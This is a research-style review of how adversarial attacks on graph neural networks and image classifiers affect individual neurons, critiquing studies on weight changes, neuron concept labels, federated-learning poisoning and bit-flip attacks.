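Rescaling a neuron's weights has opposite effects on the two measures called neuron sensitivity. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones doubles σ, so the neuron looks more sensitive. It also doubles Δ, the change in activation needed to flip the prediction, so the neuron looks less sensitive. Dividing the actual change by the required change removes the effect of scale. Zhang's sensitivity ratio is also unaffected by scale, but it ignores the outgoing weights.

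*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how badly rescaling can distort a ranking of neurons by how much their activations vary between inputs. The experiment concerned pruning, not attacks on GNNs. It rescaled each of the 256 neurons in one layer of a small image classifier by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, adjusting the outgoing weights to keep the predictions the same. The top half of the neurons before rescaling and the top half after had a Jaccard overlap of 0.35, about what two random halves would give. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights gave the same top half before and after rescaling.

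A ranking by σ would have the same problem, although these rescalings were deliberately extreme, and the scales in an ordinary trained network may be less uneven. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes how the same rescaling symmetry also undermined earlier attempts to measure how flat a network's error is around its trained weights.

A neuron with no outgoing weight is an even simpler case, because its activation can change by any amount without affecting the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, added neurons of this kind to networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As expected, random noise in the images did no more harm than before, but random noise in the weights raised the error faster in the enlarged networks because it gave the added neurons some influence on the output. A neuron that is harmless under evasion could become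 harmful under poisoning if retraining gives it an outgoing weight.

The harm a neuron does under evasion therefore depends on its change in activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. Extending the earlier calculation for one neuron to the whole last hidden layer gives the effect on the true class's lead over a rival:

change in lead = Σ_j (change in combined activation of neuron j) × (w_true,j − w_rival,j)

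Here w_true,j and w_rival,j are again neuron j's weights for the two classes. Because the terms have signs, one neuron's change can offset another's.

Suppose that w_true − w_rival is 0.18 for the (1, −1) neuron and −3 for the (0, 1) neuron. At v, the combined activation of the (1, −1) neuron changes by −5/9, which reduces the lead by 0.1, and that of the (0, 1) neuron changes by +1/3, which reduces the lead by 1.0. The (1, −1) neuron accounts for only one-eleventh of the reduction, even though it has the highest σ of the four.

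## Does an attack on a graph neural network disturb a few neurons or many?

The examples so far used a few neurons with invented weights. In a trained GNN, the damage could be just as uneven, or it could spread across the whole layer. Wu and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have examined this in GNNs. They concluded that an attack affects only a small share of the neurons, and that repairing these could make the model more robust.

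Their evidence, however, is about weights. When a GCN trained on an attacked graph, most of its weights ended up close to where they would have been without the attack. That could happen whether the attack disturbed one neuron or all of them.

### Comparing weights before and after an attack

Wu and colleagues test eight GNN architectures on four datasets, using Metattack, Nettack and random edge changes as poisoning attacks. They average the accuracies over ten runs.

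Wu and colleagues compared the weights of a two-layer GCN before and after Metattack changed 5% of the edges. They plotted heatmaps of each layer's clean weights, attacked weights and the difference between them. Only a small proportion of the weights had changed much, so they inferred that most neurons behave stably under attack.

Wu and colleagues included this comparison in the first version of their paper, from 2024. They tested three architectures on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, and cautioned that the findings needed further verification and theoretical analysis. The expanded version, published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2025, lists the conclusion about neurons as one of eleven guidelines for designing robust GNNs, but the evidence for it is still thin. Wu and colleagues do not say what share of the neurons changed, or how large a change has to be to count. They also don't compare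 the attacked network with one retrained on clean data, or repair any neurons to see whether accuracy recovers.

The paper's comparison explicitly assumes that a more robust model will have more consistent weights before and after an attack. Evasion attacks are a clear counterexample, since they cause errors without changing any weights.

Wu and colleagues also report that larger models are more robust if they have enough training data, but they define size by the number of layers, not the number of neurons in each. They also gave the deeper models more training data, which by itself improves accuracy. So these experiments can't show whether a wider layer would weaken an attack's effect by spreading it over more neurons.

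The results on transfer are more suggestive. Attacks designed against a two-layer GCN harmed three- and four-layer GCNs more than attacks designed for those deeper models did. An attacker evidently does not need to know the target's neurons. But the target might still fail through a few of them, because a false link can disturb different neurons in different networks.

### Few changed weights can mean many changed neurons

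For a GCN with 16 neurons, the first weight table on Cora has 22,928 entries, one for each pair of a word and a neuron. Suppose that training on an attacked graph noticeably changes 2% of them, or about 459 weights. The difference grid would be 98% blank, but the number of neurons involved would depend on where the changes fell:

| Position of the changed weights | Neurons with a changed weight |
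|---|---|
| All in one neuron's column | 1 of 16 |
| Spread evenly over the columns | 16 of 16, with about 29 changed weights each |
| All the weights for about 29 particular words | 16 of 16, with about 29 changed weights each |

Much smaller changes could still reach most of the layer. If 23 random weights (0.1% of the table) changed, they would be spread across about 12 of the 16 neurons on average.

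The second layer is even easier to overlook because, with Cora's seven classes, it has only 16 × 7 = 112 weights. These weights determine how much each hidden neuron contributes to each class score. An attack could change all of them, and so alter every hidden neuron's influence, while changing less than 0.5% of the network's weights.

A changed weight only matters at nodes where the corresponding word is present. If the graph stays the same and a neuron's weight vector changes by Δw, its input at node v changes by

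a·Δw

where a is again the aggregated features of v. Suppose that a paper and its neighbours use 60 different words between them. If 2% of a neuron's weights change, at random, the chance that at least one of those 60 words has a changed weight is about 70%. Each of the 16 neurons would then receive a different input at roughly 70% of such papers. Many of these differences might be small, which is why the activations have to be measured.

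The colours can also understate an effect, because many small changes can add up. If a neuron averages over a paper and three neighbours, each containing 20 words, raising every weight by 0.01 raises the neuron's input by 0.2. Raising a single weight by 0.2 instead raises the input by 0.05 if only one of the four papers contains the corresponding word. On a colour scale that runs up to 0.2, the first change would be almost invisible and the second would be the darkest cell in the grid, even though the first raises the input four times as much.

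### Where poisoning changes the weights

The way a GCN learns gives some reason to expect changes that run across neurons. At each training step, the weight that connects word i to neuron j changes in proportion to

Σ_v a(v,i) · g(v,j)

- a(v,i) is the amount of word i in the aggregated features of node v.
- g(v,j) is how strongly the training error responds to neuron j's input at v. It is zero where ReLU has switched the neuron off, and also at nodes too far from any labelled paper to affect its prediction.

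If a word does not appear near any labelled paper, the sum is zero for every neuron, so training error does not change that word's weights. *Perturb Initial Features* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2022) identified this as a general weakness of GNNs that take word lists as input. Its remedy alternates between the normal features and a version with zeros and ones swapped, adjusting the first layer to compensate, so that absent words also supply a training signal. This raised GCN accuracy by 24% in relative terms. The experiment changed how GNNs were trained but did not involve an attack.

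A mostly blank difference grid is therefore less surprising. If the clean and attacked networks start from the same random weights, any weight that training leaves unchanged in both will be identical. Weights for rare words may also change very little in both. The stability of such weights would not show how the neurons respond to an attack. This explanation has limits, because a two-layer GCN learns from the words in papers up to two links away from a labelled paper, which can include much of the vocabulary.

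A false link can introduce new words into training. Suppose an attacker links a labelled paper to one containing "enzyme", a word found in no other paper near a labelled one. If the labelled paper has one genuine neighbour and the layer takes a plain average, a is 1/3 for "enzyme". If g is 0.6, −0.3 and 0.9 for three neurons and zero for a fourth, which is off, a step size of 0.1 changes the first three neurons' weights for "enzyme" by −0.02, +0.01 and −0.03 and leaves the fourth's unchanged. The new word has therefore altered three of the four neurons, through weights that would not have moved on the clean graph.

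Metattack concentrates its changes where this could happen. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that Metattack flips a much higher proportion of edges near the labelled nodes than its overall budget would suggest. In the first version of their study, Wu and colleagues also found that the edges Metattack added had about three times the average betweenness of existing edges (0.0050 against 0.0016), so more of the shortest routes between nodes ran through them. Such shortcuts could well bring unfamiliar words to a labelled paper. Neither finding shows which neurons changed, but together with the learning rule they make the last row of the table a realistic possibility.

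This would be simple to check from the difference grid, which should have dark columns if the attack damages a few particular neurons and dark rows if it teaches the network wrong associations for a few words. Both patterns could leave the same number of dark cells, so the overall proportion that Wu and colleagues describe cannot distinguish them.

### How much do neurons change without an attack?

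Some of the difference between a clean network and a poisoned one may come from training them separately. GNN training usually starts from random weights and often includes dropout, which sets a random selection of values to zero at each step. Wu and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5. Unless both networks have the same starting weights and dropout choices, their neurons will differ even if their graphs are identical.

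*On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared GNNs that had the same data and settings but different starting weights. One network could correctly classify up to a third of the nodes that another got wrong. Predictions were less stable in models with more layers or more dropout, and more stable in wider models. In deep GNNs, the instability also appeared in the hidden layers.

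The GCN that Wu and colleagues trained on Cora misclassified 26.5% of the papers before Metattack, and the attack lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. If retraining the GCN without an attack changed a third of its errors, about 9% of the papers would go from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right, so its accuracy would hardly change. A third is the most that the instability study found, and this GCN may be more stable than that. But ordinary retraining could still plausibly change the predictions for more than 3.8% of the papers.

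The same problem applies to individual neurons. Suppose one neuron's average activation changes by 0.30 between the clean and poisoned networks, and another's by 0.12. If two clean networks typically differ by 0.28 at the first neuron and by 0.03 at the second, the attack has probably affected the second more, even though the first changed by a larger amount.

A fair comparison therefore needs several clean networks and several poisoned ones, with neurons matched across them. Networks trained after random edge changes would also help distinguish the effects of Metattack from those of any damage to the graph. Wu and colleagues already train such networks for their accuracy tests, so comparing the weights would have taken little extra work.

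The choice of nodes could also bias the result. According to *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, nodes on the periphery of the graph are the least likely to receive stable predictions. Nodes with few links are also the easiest to attack, and the two groups probably overlap. A researcher who measures neurons only at successfully attacked nodes may therefore be measuring them where ordinary retraining also changes them most.

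### Looking at activations instead

The expanded version of the study includes evidence that is closer to neuron sensitivity. It shows heatmaps of the hidden representations of 25 attacked nodes, where a node's representation is its row of activations. Beside them are the accuracies of the models under Metattack at 5% of edges. Two of the results for Cora were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after Metattack | Loss, in percentage points |
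|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5% | 69.7% | 3.8 |
| AirGNN | 76.6% | 71.9% | 4.7 |

For each node, AirGNN sets how much of that node's own features to mix back in after aggregation. It was more accurate than the GCN after the attack, but its accuracy fell further. Wu and colleagues treat higher accuracy under attack as greater robustness, which favours AirGNN, but the GCN is more robust if robustness is measured by how much accuracy is lost.

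A heatmap can show whether a few columns change much more than the rest, which the weight grids cannot show directly. But 25 nodes are only about 1% of the 2,485 papers in this version of Cora, and a neuron that is steady at those nodes may change a lot at others. The models were also retrained, so the heatmaps combine the effects of new weights and altered edges. They show only that hidden values and accuracy change together, not that a particular neuron caused the errors.

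Counting the disturbed neurons in a heatmap requires a threshold. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons, of which two change by 0.5 on average, six by 0.1 and eight by 0.02. The attack disturbs two neurons if the threshold is 0.2, eight if it is 0.05, and all 16 if it is 0.01. Taking the top tenth, as Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't avoid the problem, because every layer has a top tenth no matter how many neurons the attack disturbs.

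Another measure is the share of the total change that comes from the most sensitive neurons. In the example, the two largest changes add up to 1.0 out of a total of 1.76, or 57%. However, chance alone can concentrate a good deal of the change in a few neurons. In a large layer whose weights are all drawn at random from the same bell curve, no neuron is special. Yet when a false link changes the features at one node, the 10% of neurons whose inputs change most will account for about 26% of the total change in inputs. If ReLU keeps a random half of the neurons at zero both before and after the attack, the most sensitive 10% will account for about 44% of the total change in activations.

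Trained weights are not random, so these figures are only a baseline. They suggest that an edge attack will usually change many neurons by uneven amounts, since a neuron's input stays the same only if its weights happen to cancel the change in the features. Evidence that a GNN has a few unusually sensitive neurons would have to show more concentration than this, preferably averaged over many nodes. Averaging should even out chance differences between neurons, because different false links change the features in different directions.

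An evasion attack would make the measurement much simpler, because it needs no retraining. Wu and colleagues list evasion attacks as future work. Their code is public, and recording the hidden activations before and after each attack would take little more than running the trained model twice.

### Would repairing the changed neurons help?

Even a reliable count of the disturbed neurons would not show whether they cause the errors. Wu and colleagues reason that if only a small proportion of neurons are sensitive, it should be possible to improve robustness by finding and repairing them. A small proportion alone does not guarantee this, because the neurons that change most may have little influence on the class scores, or the rest of the network may depend on the altered values after retraining.

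Finding damaged neurons by comparing weights is also difficult in practice because it requires a model trained on the clean graph. Anyone who has such a model can use it instead of repairing the poisoned one. A working defence would have to identify the neurons in some other way.

A researcher could still turn the comparison into an experiment by training a clean and a poisoned GCN from the same starting weights, then copying individual neurons from the first into the second. In a 16-neuron GCN on Cora, copying one neuron would replace 1,433 incoming weights and seven outgoing ones. If copying two neurons recovered most of the 3.8 points that the GCN lost under Metattack, while copying two randomly chosen neurons recovered little, the damage would lie mainly in a few neurons. Copying every neuron should recover most of the loss, as it did when Zügner and Günnemann swapped all the weights.

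Partial transplants might be harder to interpret. Neurons are trained together, so a clean neuron may work poorly among poisoned ones, for example if its outgoing weights balance those of a neighbour that has since changed. Transplanting one neuron could lower the accuracy even though transplanting all 16 would restore it. The experiment would have to include transplants of groups of different sizes and compare each group with random groups of the same size.

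## What do neurons in a graph neural network respond to, and does that explain their fragility?

We could know which neurons an attack disturbs without knowing what those neurons normally do. Some neurons have a recognisable role. In a GNN that classifies molecules, for example, one neuron may be active mainly at carbon rings. Suppressing the neurons that attacks disturb could remove information the model needs if most of them have roles like this, but might do little harm if most have no clear role.

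In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) matched individual GNN neurons to concepts that a person can name. They present it as the first neuron-level study of GNN interpretability, though in 2021 Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues had already looked for groups of GNN neurons that are active together, work they built on in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (2022). Neither team attacked its models.

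### How a neuron gets a label

The models that Xuanyuan and colleagues studied classify whole graphs, not single nodes. Each model computes activations for every node, adds up each neuron's activations over the graph, and calculates the class scores from these totals.

To label a neuron, the procedure first marks each node yes if the neuron's activation on that node is above a threshold, and no otherwise. It tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the best match.

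The candidate concepts start from a list of simple statements that are true or false of each node, such as "is oxygen", "is next to a nitrogen" or "has exactly one neighbour". The researchers choose a list for each dataset. For each neuron, the search keeps the ten best-matching statements, combines them with the others using "and", "or" and "not", and scores the results. It then keeps the ten best combinations and extends them the same way, up to a fixed length.

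The score for one graph is

score = (nodes where both are yes / nodes where either is yes) × (activation at nodes where both are yes / total activation)

where "both" means the neuron and the concept. The first fraction measures how well the two sets of nodes overlap. The second lowers the score if much of the neuron's activation lies outside the concept. The final score is the average over all graphs, and a perfect match scores 1.

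Take an invented molecule with a nitro group, which is a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens, attached to a chain of three carbons. A neuron's activation is 0.6 at the nitrogen, 0.9 at each oxygen, 0.1 at the nearest carbon and zero at the other two. Three concepts would score as follows:

| Concept | Score at threshold 0.5 | Score at threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Is oxygen | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Is oxygen or nitrogen | 0.96 | 0.72 |
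| Is nitrogen or next to a nitrogen | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The search would choose the third concept only because the low threshold counts the faint activation at the carbon. Without that activation, the second concept would score 1 instead. A label is therefore the best match from a human-written list, and small activations can change which concept matches best. The label also reflects a correlation, since the procedure compares activations with concepts without changing either.

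### Nitro groups, film casts and long training

Xuanyuan and colleagues trained GNNs with 64 neurons per layer on four datasets. These are some of the neurons they describe from three of them:

| Dataset | What each graph shows | Classes | Neuron | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | A molecule | Mutagenic or not | 0 | Carbon rings |
| | | | 50 | Nitro groups |
| Reddit-Binary | Users who reply to each other | Q&A or discussion | 51 | A few users answering many others |
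| IMDB-Binary | Actors who appear together | Action or romance | 21 | Nodes with at most 7 links |
| | | | 12 | Nodes with at most 5 links |

The fourth dataset consists of proteins. Many of the IMDB neurons had a perfect score of 1, while scores on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary clustered around 0.5. The IMDB result is not very surprising, because nodes in that dataset have no features of their own. The model therefore has little information beyond the pattern of links, and every concept on the list concerned the number of links.

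Labels fitted neurons less well after longer training. Two MUTAG models, trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data, had the same test accuracy, but the neurons of the model trained for 100 passes were much easier to label. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 passes with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability dropped sharply while accuracy improved little. In ten-layer models, interpretability scores also fell from the early layers to the later ones. A high score is weak evidence that training created a detector, because neurons in a barely trained GNN can also score highly.

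On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, simple concepts only partly described the most important neurons, whose interpretability scores were near 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues measured importance by how differently a neuron contributes to the two class scores.

### Concepts spread over several neurons

One reason for middling scores may be that a GNN stores several concepts in the same neurons. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò tested this in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), using graphs built from triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. They trained 250 networks of each type, with 16 neurons per layer, which is ample for four shapes. For each shape, they found the combination of neurons that best indicated whether a node was part of that shape.

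In 88% of the GCNs that averaged activations over the graph, at least two shapes had almost the same combination. The figure was 44% for GIN, which Xuanyuan and colleagues mostly used. GIN adds up neighbours' values without the GCN's link weights. Many of the networks were still accurate because their final stages could separate the shapes again. But a neuron labelled "triangle" in such a network might also respond to squares, so an attacker who completed a square would change its activation in a way that one would not expect from its label.

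A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate concepts that share neurons. It learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of "features", only a few of which can be active at once. Each feature corresponds to a particular combination of neurons. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained one on GraphCast, a GNN that forecasts the weather on a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe. Each node has 512 activations per layer, and the autoencoder rebuilt those of the eighth layer from 4,096 features, with at most 32 active at a node.

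One of the features tracked tropical cyclones. It detected them with an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no misses or false alarms, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. MacMillan and Ouellette also raised or lowered this feature by up to 50% while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida. Raising it strengthened the forecast storm and lowering it weakened the storm, although the largest increase made the storm physically implausible.

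Any search for sensitive neurons can miss a meaningful feature that is spread across many of them. If a feature were spread evenly over 512 neurons, raising it by 1 would move each neuron by only about 0.04, so an attack could change the feature greatly without making any neuron stand out. Measuring σ on the features of a sparse autoencoder would reveal such a change, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error would also have to be checked under attack.

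Other recent work looks beyond single neurons. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an autoencoder that compresses 256 activations from a graph-based molecule model into 128 values for comparison with chemical properties such as polarity. In *ActiMine-GNN* (2025), Raj and Mileo reduced GCN activations to on or off and built a small decision tree from sets of neurons that switch on together. In *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), Magister and Liò instead built concepts into the GNN's layers, so that nodes pass concepts to each other directly.

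### Are the sensitive neurons the meaningful ones?

An attack could disturb a neuron by imitating the concept that it detects. For example, a neuron in a citation model might be active at papers linked to work on genetic algorithms. If an attacker added such a link to a paper on neural networks, the neuron would become active there too. It would be working properly, because the altered graph does contain the link. An attack can also hide a concept. In IMDB-Binary, adding one link to an actor who has five would take that actor outside neuron 12's concept but not outside neuron 21's, and the two neurons favour opposite genres.

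Alternatively, the attack could exploit a response with no clear meaning. For example, a neuron might have learned a large weight for a rare word because the word happened to appear in a few labelled papers. Linking the target to another paper with that word would then change the neuron's activation without imitating any useful feature.

Removing the neuron, by setting its activation to zero everywhere, should help tell these cases apart. The table assumes that the neuron's change contributed to the model's errors:

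| Why the neuron moves | Clean accuracy after removal | Accuracy under the same attack after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The attack imitates or hides a useful concept that only this neuron detects | Falls | May rise, but less so on inputs that need the concept |
| The attack imitates or hides a useful concept that other neurons also detect | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| The attack exploits a response with no useful meaning | Barely changes | Rises |

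The second row is a real possibility. Xuanyuan and colleagues found at least three neurons in their MUTAG model that detected nitro groups, and concluded that removing neurons one at a time is a poor way to measure their importance in GNNs. A fair test would remove all the neurons with similar labels together, and again compare the effect with that of removing random groups.

In image networks, clean accuracy depended on the sensitive neurons, which fits the first row best. This does not prove that those neurons represent concepts we can name, since accuracy can depend on a neuron that nobody knows how to describe.

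A researcher could also check a neuron's label against the attack. Suppose the label is "has at most seven links", and the attacker links a node that has seven to one that has three. The label stops being true only for the first node, which now has eight links. If the neuron's activation changes by 0.9 at that node and by a total of 0.3 at all the others, up to 75% of the change is consistent with the label. If the figures are reversed, most of the change has some other cause.

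None of these studies combines concept labels with sensitivity scores in this way. Xuanyuan and colleagues labelled neurons without attacking the models. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that an attack had changed, but did not label them.

The closest work is *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026), which looks for the parts of a GNN that carry out a known algorithm. It compares a clean input with a corrupted one and scores each connection between two neurons by multiplying the change in the first neuron's activation by the rate at which the error responds to the second neuron. The score therefore reflects the effect on the error as well as the change in activation.

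He and colleagues tested the method on a GNN that had learned to find shortest paths. Theory predicted that ten of the network's parameters would be enough for the task, and the method identified the right ones from 18,240 connections. However, they corrupted the graph by setting all the edge lengths to zero and swapping the values that mark the starting node, with the links left in place, rather than by attacking it.

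Adapting the method to attacks would need some care because it averages the scores over nodes before dropping the sign. A connection that is harmful at one node and helpful at another can therefore appear unimportant.

### Do defences make GNNs easier to interpret?

If attacks exploit responses with no clear meaning, a successful defence might make a GNN easier to interpret. In *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025) compared six GNNs with and without seven defences, on three citation networks and two networks of Amazon products. They report no results on attacked graphs, so their benchmark measures the effects of defences but not of attacks.

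It also concerns explanations of predictions, not neurons. For each prediction, a program called GNNExplainer produced a mask that scores how much each input feature mattered. Lukyanov and colleagues then measured, among other things, how faithfully the masked input reproduced the model's behaviour (fidelity) and how much the mask changed when they added noise to the graph (stability, where lower is better). The ranges below cover the seven defences:

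| Graphs and models | Measure | No defence | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation networks, two layers | Fidelity | 0.846 | 0.994 to 0.999 |
| | Stability | 1.504 | 0.160 to 0.304 |
| Amazon networks, three layers | Fidelity | 0.925 | 0.843 to 0.856 |
| | Stability | 2.436 | 0.482 to 0.991 |

Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that all the defences improved interpretability, and suggest that they work like regularization, which discourages a model from fitting noise. The stability results support this, but fidelity fell with every defence in the three-layer Amazon models, although by less than the typical spread between runs. The researchers also single out adversarial training as bad for stability, but in the two-layer citation models it improved stability from 1.504 to 0.257.

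Better scores on these measures don't necessarily mean that a model has more meaningful neurons. A model that gave every node the same class regardless of its input would have nearly perfect fidelity, because its predictions would be the same under any mask. The masks also cover features, not edges, so they cannot show whether a defended model relies less on false links. A more direct test would be to label the neurons of the same GNN with and without a defence, then attack both versions.

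## What does an attacker gain by working through particular neurons?

An attacker who can calculate how each possible link would change the class scores gains little from studying neurons, because the scores already include every neuron's contribution. Concentrating on one neuron can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose a paper's true class leads by 1.0. Linking it to paper C would reduce the lead by 1.2 through the chosen neuron but increase it by 0.9 through the others, so the prediction would not change. Linking it to paper E would reduce the lead by 0.5 through the chosen neuron and by 0.6 through the others, which is enough to flip the prediction. An attacker who looked only at the chosen neuron would pick C, because it has the larger effect there.

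Targeting particular neurons is more useful to an attacker who sees only part of the model or who can change its stored weights. Researchers have tried both kinds of attack on GNNs.

### An attacker inside a shared model

In vertical federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation holds different features of the same nodes, as a bank and a shop might hold different facts about the same customers. Each runs its own GNN and sends the activations to a server, which combines them to predict each node's class.

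Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Efficient Adversarial Attack Against Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, designed NA2, an attack for a dishonest party in vertical federated graph learning. That party can inspect its own GNN but not the server's model. During training, it traces which of its neurons contribute most to each class and uses them to choose which of its training features to alter. It then builds a shadow model, which substitutes for the server's model, and uses it to plan an ordinary attack on the trained system. NA2 therefore combines poisoning with evasion, and it uses the neurons only for the poisoning.

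The table shows how often one such ordinary attack, FGA, succeeded when each party used a GCN. FGA uses derivatives to choose its changes.

| Dataset | FGA alone | With randomly chosen features altered | With features chosen by NA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 17% | 23% | 52% |
| Citeseer | 29% | 59% | 86% |

On Citeseer, altering random features produced more than half of the gain. Choosing the features through neurons added 27 percentage points over random choice there and 29 on Cora, although the total gains on the two datasets were very different. Random alterations could weaken another attack, GradArgmax. NA2 also beat an existing attack on this kind of joint model, Graph-Fraudster, which succeeded 40% of the time on Cora and 51% on Citeseer.

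These experiments intervene on GNNs, and the control shows that the choice of features matters, but not that the attacker needs to examine neurons to make that choice. A feature that feeds an important neuron will often also have a large effect on the class scores, so an attacker might find much the same features by measuring that effect directly.

The attack also has a cost. The joint model's clean accuracy on Cora fell from 78.3% to 74.2%, which the other parties might notice.

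Part of NA2's gain comes from making the joint model rely more on the attacker's data. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the attacker's contribution to the model and the attack's success. To see why this would help, suppose a node's true class leads by 2.0, with 1.5 coming from the honest party's data and 0.5 from the attacker's. If the attacker later reverses its part, the lead falls to 1.0 and the prediction doesn't change. But if training has shifted the contributions to 0.7 from the honest party and 1.3 from the attacker, the same reversal puts the true class behind by 0.6. The attacker gains this influence without finding any neuron that is unusually easy to disturb.

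### Neurons 9 and 13

Chen and colleagues also plotted the activations in the last layer of the attacker's GNN. Neurons 9 and 13 dominate for clean nodes, but other neurons dominate after a successful attack.

This looks like an attack that works by disabling two neurons, but the same plot could arise in other ways. Here are some invented activations:

| Neuron | Clean node | Attacked node | Change |
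|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 13 | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | +2.1 |

Neurons 9 and 13 no longer rank first and second, but neuron 4 accounts for 75% of the total change. A ranking by σ, the average change under attack, would put neuron 4 first. NA2 ranks neurons by importance on clean data, so it would miss neuron 4.

Any successful attack is also likely to cause some change of this kind. If neurons 9 and 13 signal the true class, a misclassified node will usually have a different pattern of activations, whichever method the attacker used. A more informative comparison would include nodes where the attack failed and nodes where FGA succeeded without NA2. Researchers could also restore the clean values of neurons 9 and 13 at the attacked nodes before sending the activations to the server. If the predictions recovered, and restoring two random neurons had little effect,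 this would show that the damage passes through neurons 9 and 13.

### One neuron in an image classifier

Suri and Evans, whose measure Δ is the smallest change in a neuron's output that flips a prediction, used it to attack image classifiers. They compared their single-neuron attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the whole model's error. These are the success rates when both attacks had the same limit on the overall size of the change to the image:

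| Classifier | PGD | Most sensitive neuron | 16 most sensitive, tried separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 58.3% | 30.4% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 97.8% | 33.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 34.8% | 9.4% | 31.8% |

On the ordinary ImageNet model, targeting one neuron worked nearly as well as attacking the whole model. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, it worked only a third as often, and the attacker had to try about 16 neurons to match the whole-model attack. In the last column, an attack on an image counts as successful if any of the 16 attempts succeeds. Suri and Evans ranked the neurons separately for each image, so a high success rate doesn't mean that one weak neuron fails on every image.

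The error may not pass through the chosen neuron either. The attack first calculates what the network would output if only that neuron changed by Δ. It then searches for an image that produces a similar output, through any combination of neurons. Some results suggest that other neurons often produce the error. In the adversarially trained models, attacks succeeded even when aimed at the nearly constant neurons mentioned earlier, which no image is likely to move by Δ.

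Targeting a neuron may instead help by giving the search a specific goal. Suri and Evans trained another CIFAR-10 classifier to avoid relying heavily on any single neuron. With a limit on the change to each pixel, PGD fooled it on 49.5% of images, while targeting 16 neurons one at a time fooled it on 66.9%. PGD can miss changes that would fool a classifier, so an attacker who has calculated every neuron's effect may still benefit from targeting a few of them.

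An attacker who cannot see the target model can also benefit from working through neurons. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) weights each neuron in a layer of an available image model by its contribution to the output. It then alters the image to suppress the helpful neurons and strengthen the harmful ones, aiming to damage features that other models also use. NA2's attacker is in a similar position and also chooses neurons by importance.

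By contrast, *PEANUT* (2026) describes an attack on GNNs that changes links to alter the nodes' representations as much as possible, without controlling which neurons change. Even a large change in the representations does not affect the predicted class if the class scores keep their order. The attack did more harm when the GNN predicted a number for each graph, because almost any change in the output then affects the error.

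### Changing the weights in memory

Bit-flip attacks alter the trained model's weights, which are stored in memory as ones and zeros, and leave the graph unchanged. One known method is Rowhammer, which repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells to disturb the cells next to it.

A single flip changes one weight, so it directly affects one neuron, though possibly at many nodes. A false link typically changes many neurons at a few nodes.

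The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the computer stores the weight. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one bit of the exponent can turn an ordinary weight into an extremely large one. Many devices save memory by using 8-bit integers instead, and one flip can then change the weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256.

In *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2023) tested 8-bit versions of GIN, mostly on predicting the properties of molecules. They first tried an attack from image recognition that flips the bits that most increase the model's error. On one dataset it needed 953 flips to reduce the model to guessing, and on another it had not succeeded after 2,662. An attacker could realistically make only 24 to 50 precise flips.

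The new attack needed fewer than 33 flips on average. It takes inputs for which the model's outputs differ strongly and looks for flips that make those outputs alike, so the GNN can no longer tell graphs apart. The same number of random flips had little effect. On two datasets of social networks, where a graph's class depends less on its structure, the image-recognition attack did about as well as the new one.

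This is direct evidence that changing a few hidden units can ruin a GNN, because 33 flips can alter the weights of at most 33 neurons. But the attacker rewrites those weights, often drastically, and a neuron that can ruin the model when its weights change may hardly respond to a false link in the graph.

*Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2025) tests GNNs with 32-bit weights. Flipping one bit in the last layer of GraphSAGE, another common GNN, lowered its accuracy on Cora from 79.8% to 66%, but the paper doesn't compare this with a random flip. It does compare chosen and random flips in six other cases, using the lowest flip rate that reduced accuracy. In five of them, chosen flips lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more than random flips. The sixth case tested GAT, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and its accuracy on Cora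 fell to 51% with chosen flips and 74% with random ones.

The choice of layer made a larger difference. In a three-layer GCN on Cora, accuracy was 68% after 917 flips in the first layer, but 21% after only 22 flips in the third. One likely reason is that a first-layer weight for a rare word affects few papers, while a last-layer weight can affect a class score for almost every paper.

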